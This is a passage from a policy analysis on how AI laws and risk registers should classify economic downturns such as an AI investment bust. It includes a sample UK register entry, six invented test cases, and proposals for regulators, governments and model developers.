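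The experiments gave little evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Only one rating for immediate harm fell, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people slightly more worried about what AI could do now. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

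The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once argued that talk of extinction was a distraction, welcomed the paper and said he had already changed his mind. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI ethics and AI safety campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

The experiments measured how individuals answered questions after reading a few headlines. They can't show what happens to a foundation's budget or a parliament's timetable, where time and money spent on one danger may not be available for another, even if people worry equally about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open how institutions set their agendas, spend money and choose experts.

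The results also provide little evidence about economic risks. Participants ranked job losses among their most pressing concerns, along with bias and misinformation, but the paper reports no ratings for recessions, financial crises or falling share prices. It groups immediate harms into one category. A bust doesn't fit easily into either of the two main categories, since it had not yet happened and would not threaten human survival. The experiments took place before most of the AI company borrowing that worried investors in 2026.

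Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether economic warnings reduce concern about extinction. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article made the same point about immediate harms in general. Economic warnings could easily have a different effect from warnings about other immediate harms. People who see a headline about an AI bubble may conclude that the technology doesn't work, which they would have no reason to conclude from a headline about a biased hiring program. Researchers could test this by showing one group articles about a bust in which AI disappoints and another group articles about a bust in which AI succeeds but profits come too late, then asking both how much they fear losing control of AI.

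## Writing the scope and testing it on cases

Someone drafting an AI law or a risk register can place economic downturns in one of four ways:

- as a full AI risk, listed beside misuse and loss of control
- in a separate economic category with its own rules
- as a risk factor, mentioned only where it makes another danger more or less likely
- outside the framework, with a note naming the body responsible for them

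The best choice depends on what people will use the document for.

### Matching the placement to the document

A law for model developers should exclude downturns and name the body that deals with them. A developer can test its models and restrict who uses them, but it can't decide how much an insurer lends to a data-centre owner. The exclusion should cover the downturn but not the act that caused it. If a model helps criminals shut down a payment system, its developer should still be accountable for the attack, even if most of the damage is economic.

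A national risk register works better with a separate economic category. A government has to prepare for an investment bust however it classifies the risk, and most of the officials who do so will not be AI specialists. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) sorts 26 long-term risks into seven themes, with separate themes for technology and economics. The economic theme covers global supply chains, emerging financial systems and skills shortages, so an AI investment bust would probably need a new entry.

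British officials also use a version of the risk-factor placement. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls AI a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually does damage. Officials responsible for sudden emergencies, such as cyberattacks, must show how AI could make them worse. In Toby Ord's approach, the influence runs the other way, and a recession might make an AI catastrophe more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed and Jarvis, 2026), a parliamentary question and answer, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

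An incident database should also use a separate category, with a field that records whether an AI system did anything to cause the harm. A researcher who wants to count malfunctions could then filter out falls in share prices. Warnings about a possible bubble don't belong among the incidents, because nothing has happened yet.

Opinion surveys are the best place to treat downturns as a full AI risk. Respondents will think of share prices when they see "AI", whatever the researchers intended, so it's better to include downturns openly and ask about each risk separately.

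Downturns fit best as a risk factor in a research agenda on AI catastrophes. Researchers need to know whether a crash would slow AI development or cut safety budgets, but they don't need to forecast every recession.

### What the wording has to settle

The drafter should first name the cause. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), AI can create new weaknesses in the financial system, trigger a crisis that exposes old ones, or make shocks from abroad more likely. A definition that says only "caused by AI" doesn't specify which of these count. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank's deputy governor treated the use of AI by financial firms separately from investment in AI across the economy (Breeden, 2026). Copying this distinction would be useful because it separates a trading failure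 from an investment bust.

The next choice is which kind of loss to count. Output and jobs are better measures than share prices, and the wording needs to include both because a shock that displaces workers might hardly reduce output.

A threshold needs a baseline as well as a number. The safest baseline is an official forecast published before the trouble began, since nobody can adjust it afterwards. If forecasters expected output to grow by 1.5% and it shrank by 0.5%, the loss is about 2%.

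The scope should set two time limits. The first is how far ahead to estimate likelihood. The British register uses five years for most risks but two for malicious ones such as cyberattacks, because those change faster. The second is how soon the loss must follow the cause. Without this second limit, someone could blame a recession in 2035 on a bust in 2028.

The wording should also name one lead body that has the power to act, and list indicators that it can check now. Indicators need exact definitions. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade (financially strong) companies. The Federal Reserve's figure for AI debt that year was higher, about 31%, because it counted more borrowers and compared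 them with a smaller market. Either figure would fit a register that said only "watch AI's share of the bond market".

### A sample entry

This entry is for a British national risk register.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Recession after a fall in AI investment |
| Placement | Economic risks, with a link to AI as a chronic risk |
| Cause required | A sharp fall in AI investment or in AI companies' share prices, without which the loss would not have reached the threshold. No AI system has to malfunction. |
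| Loss counted | UK output and jobs. Lost share value does not count. |
| Threshold | Over a full year, output averages at least 1% below the last official forecast made before the fall, or unemployment averages at least one percentage point above it. |
| Time limit | The loss begins within two years of the fall. |
| Reasonable worst case | US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points, and UK output falls by 2.2%. |
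| Likelihood | 5–25% within five years |
| Impact | 5 out of 5 for economic cost, with deaths scored separately |
| Responsible body | The Treasury leads. The Bank of England tests lenders, and the Department for Work and Pensions prepares support for people who lose their jobs. |
| Indicators | Hyperscalers' cash flow after investment, planned AI spending, new AI debt by type of lender, withdrawals from private credit funds, and the share of businesses that pay for AI |
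| Links | Job losses from AI, failure of AI trading systems, cyberattacks on payments, cuts to AI safety research |
| Review | Every year, and whenever forecasts of AI investment fall by a fifth |

The worst case comes from a scenario in the Bank of England's July report. The Bank gave no probability for it, so the likelihood is based on the earlier rough estimate of a 25% chance of an AI-led US recession within ten years. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance over five years is about 13%. If only half of those recessions were as bad as the Bank's scenario, the chance would be about 7%, which is in the same band. Wide bands are useful here because there is no good basis for choosing between 7% and 13%.

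UK output is roughly £3 trillion a year, so a fall of 2.2% is about £66 billion. In the British method, the worst type of damage largely determines the impact score, and £66 billion would probably earn a 5. That would put the entry in the same square of the government's risk chart as a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The two are not equally bad, but the scale stops at 5. Scoring deaths separately shows the difference.

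The indicators focus on debt because the Bank attributed about half of the lost output in its scenario to companies' higher borrowing costs, compared with about 36% to lower share prices. Hyperscalers' cash flow is a useful early sign. It was already declining in July, which made the companies more dependent on lenders. Meanwhile, analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler spending in 2028 had risen from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion in about seven months.

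### Six cases

These invented cases show what the entry covers.

1. **Trading failure.** AI trading agents at several funds misread a false news report and sell AI companies' shares. Prices fall by 15% and recover the next day.
2. **Attack on payments.** Criminals use an AI model to break into a payment system and destroy its records. Payments are unreliable for weeks, and output for the year is 1% below forecast.
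3. **Investment bust.** Investors lose faith in AI companies' profits and hyperscalers cancel their orders. Every AI system works properly, but UK output is 2% below forecast.
4. **Mass layoffs.** Employers replace 1.5 million office workers within a year, and shops lose customers. Output is only 0.5% below forecast because AI does the missing workers' jobs, but unemployment is three points above it. AI investment keeps rising.
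5. **Pause.** Governments ban the training of larger models for two years. AI shares fall, builders stop work on data centres, and output is 1.2% below forecast.
6. **Ordinary recession.** Expensive energy causes a recession while AI investment continues. Unemployment reaches 9%, but would have been 7% if companies had not used AI to replace workers.

The table shows whether each case falls under the entry as written, and what happens when the drafter changes a single clause.

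| Case | As written | Cause must be an AI system's behaviour instead | Lost share value also counts | Any contribution by AI counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading failure | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Attack on payments | Out | In | Out | In |
| Investment bust | In | Out | In | In |
| Mass layoffs | Out | In | Out | In |
| Pause | In | Out | In | In |
| Ordinary recession | Out | Out | Out | In |

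Every case changes category at least once. The clause about an AI system's behaviour matters most, because it removes both cases the entry was written for and brings in two others. Counting lost share value brings in a one-day scare in which hardly anyone lost a job. If any contribution by AI counts, the entry covers nearly every recession in an economy where most companies use AI.

The cases that the entry leaves out should be recorded elsewhere. The trading failure belongs in an incident database, and financial regulators should deal with it. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England was already examining how AI agents at different institutions might respond to similar information. The attack belongs with other cyberattacks, which the register assesses over two years. Mass layoffs need their own economic entry, which could also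 record the extra two percentage points of unemployment in the ordinary recession.

The pause is the hardest case to place. Under the entry as written, a safety measure can cause an "AI risk", and opponents of a pause would quote that. It's still better to keep the case in the entry, record what triggered it, and weigh its economic cost against the harm avoided when deciding on the pause. If a drafter excluded any fall in investment that a government causes, the Treasury would have no plan for a recession its own government might cause. Lenders can prepare for a pause without taking a side on it. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), the Bank's current exercise on private markets already assumes a deep recession in which AI companies lose value and AI development is held back.

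### Three drafting errors

Each event should have one main entry, with links from any other lists that cover it. A bust might appear in a database of AI harms, in an economic register and, if a lender fails, in a list of banking crises. Adding up the three lists would then count the same lost output three times. This will matter more if several things go wrong together. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing, government debt and high interest rates made it more likely that several weaknesses would cause trouble at once.

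Another error is to add up dangers that work in different ways. Suppose the five-year chances are 13% for a bust, 5% for a slump after mass layoffs and 2% for a severe attack on the payment system. A report might add these and announce a 20% risk of an "AI downturn". That is close to the chance of at least one happening, which is about 19% if they are independent. But nobody can tell from the total whether to spend money on cybersecurity or unemployment benefits, and the company that runs the payment system can only reduce the 2%.

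The third error is to give a duty to someone who can't carry it out. Cecchetti and colleagues want AI providers to have "skin in the game", so that they lose money when their systems do harm. But they say that regulating AI providers is beyond the scope of the EU authorities that protect the financial system as a whole. Legislators would have to create the requirement, after settling who is legally responsible when an AI system causes a loss.

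A body with the power to act may also leave it unused. The British Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators oversee the services it provides to banks. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026, but when Breeden wrote in April, the Treasury had not designated any supplier. A register could include a deadline for the responsible body to decide.

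### What financial authorities can do

Financial authorities have the best tools against a trading failure or a bust. Cecchetti and colleagues think existing rules are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them as AI spreads through finance. Banks might need more capital to absorb losses from cyberattacks, and more cash or easily sold assets in case depositors withdraw money faster. Supervisors could also demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly. Central banks may have to lend more quickly and to more kinds of institution.

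For markets, they propose wider and more frequent use of circuit breakers, which stop trading when a price moves too far. A circuit breaker would suit the first case because it gives people time to discover that the news report was false. But prices can swing more wildly as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely, and trading may move to countries with looser rules. Circuit breakers would also do little about an investment bust, because a pause in trading doesn't help a data-centre owner who can't repay a loan.

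Disclosure helps with some dangers more than others. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest labels that tell customers when a fund uses AI to choose its investments. In the speech the IMF published, Gita Gopinath suggested that financial firms might also have to reveal where their models come from and how they would stop those models from all selling at once. Regulators could use that information to find funds that rely on the same model. Neither proposal would show who holds the debt of a struggling data centre. That would require disclosure of loans, leases and guarantees.

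The Bank of England found that its AI scenario was no worse for the economy than the scenarios in its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which British banks had withstood. This is fairly reassuring about an investment bust, but it provides no evidence about mass layoffs, because the Bank left effects on the labour market for later work. The scenario also assumed that the markets for British and American government bonds would keep working, and the Bank said the consequences could have been more serious otherwise.

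Different tests suit other cases. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep operating through cyberattacks and other disruption. The Bank was also preparing an exercise on how authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once. For trading systems, it is working with other countries to simulate when AI agents start to herd, which might also show how to design the agents' goals to prevent herding. In October, officials were considering AI turmoil as the subject of their next test of the whole financial system.

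### What governments can do

Unemployment insurance is useful in all the cases where people lose their jobs, and it can be paid without first working out whether AI caused the loss. Gopinath argued that most countries could make it more generous and cover more workers, which would give people time to find a suitable job instead of taking the first one. She also recommended considering wage insurance, which replaces part of the income a worker loses by moving to a lower-paid job. If someone who earned £40,000 has to take a job paying £28,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays £6,000 a year.

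Gopinath's tax proposal applies only to displacement. In several countries, including the United States and Germany, companies pay less tax on machines and software that replace workers than on those that help them. She wanted governments to reconsider this advantage but did not call for a special tax on AI. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, companies automate too much even when the tax system is neutral, which suggests that ending the advantage would not be enough.

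The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* describes a broader plan by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School. To make a crash less likely, he wants Congress to restrict circular financing and the Justice Department to prosecute accounting fraud. He would also make companies choose between developing AI software and owning the chips and data centres it runs on, as the Glass–Steagall legislation of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. To respond to a crash, he proposes larger unemployment benefits, public jobs programmes like those of the New Deal, and public research centres that buy bankrupt data centres and rent out their computing power.

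The measures meant for use after a crash are easier to defend because they do little harm if no crash comes. Limits on circular financing would have been more useful before companies borrowed so much. If Congress suddenly banned supplier guarantees, small data-centre companies might be unable to renew their loans, and the law could set off the bust it was meant to prevent. A gradual limit on new guarantees would be safer. Separating software businesses from data-centre businesses could also backfire. The companies could still sign long contracts with each other, but a data-centre owner would no longer have a profitable software business to help pay its debts.

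Buying bankrupt data centres would also keep AI research going after a crash. Ramzanali would welcome this, but some safety researchers would not. A government that wanted to use the crash to slow dangerous research could attach conditions to the computing power it rented out.

Ramzanali thinks no existing American agency can manage all this and suggests a new one for digital markets. The new agency could help with competition between AI companies, but bank supervisors and employment offices would still need their own powers, because a digital regulator can't lend to a bank or pay benefits.

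### What a model developer can do

Model developers have the most control over the attack on payments. They can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use, test whether a model can break into well-defended computers, and withdraw a model that proves too risky. Governments can also assess these risks themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in October, Britain's AI minister said the country could not rely solely on the companies to do so. He cited the AI Security Institute's more than 100 technical specialists and announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents.

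A developer can do less about trading failures, because the funds decide how to use its models and how much to borrow. It could still give many copies of a model the same bad news, test how they respond, and share the results with regulators. Gopinath suggested that the companies using the models should run similar tests against "events like no other".

In the case of mass layoffs, a developer can help most by sharing information. Its records show which tasks customers are handing over to AI, perhaps months before the change appears in official statistics. Publishing totals by occupation would give governments more time to prepare without revealing what any one customer does. Refusing to sell models for office work would help less, because those customers would probably just go to a competitor.

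To make an investment bust less likely, a developer would have to borrow carefully. It could order fewer chips, keep more cash and make sure its customers could switch suppliers if it went bankrupt. Those are decisions for its finance department, and lenders and auditors are better placed to check them than the people who test its models.
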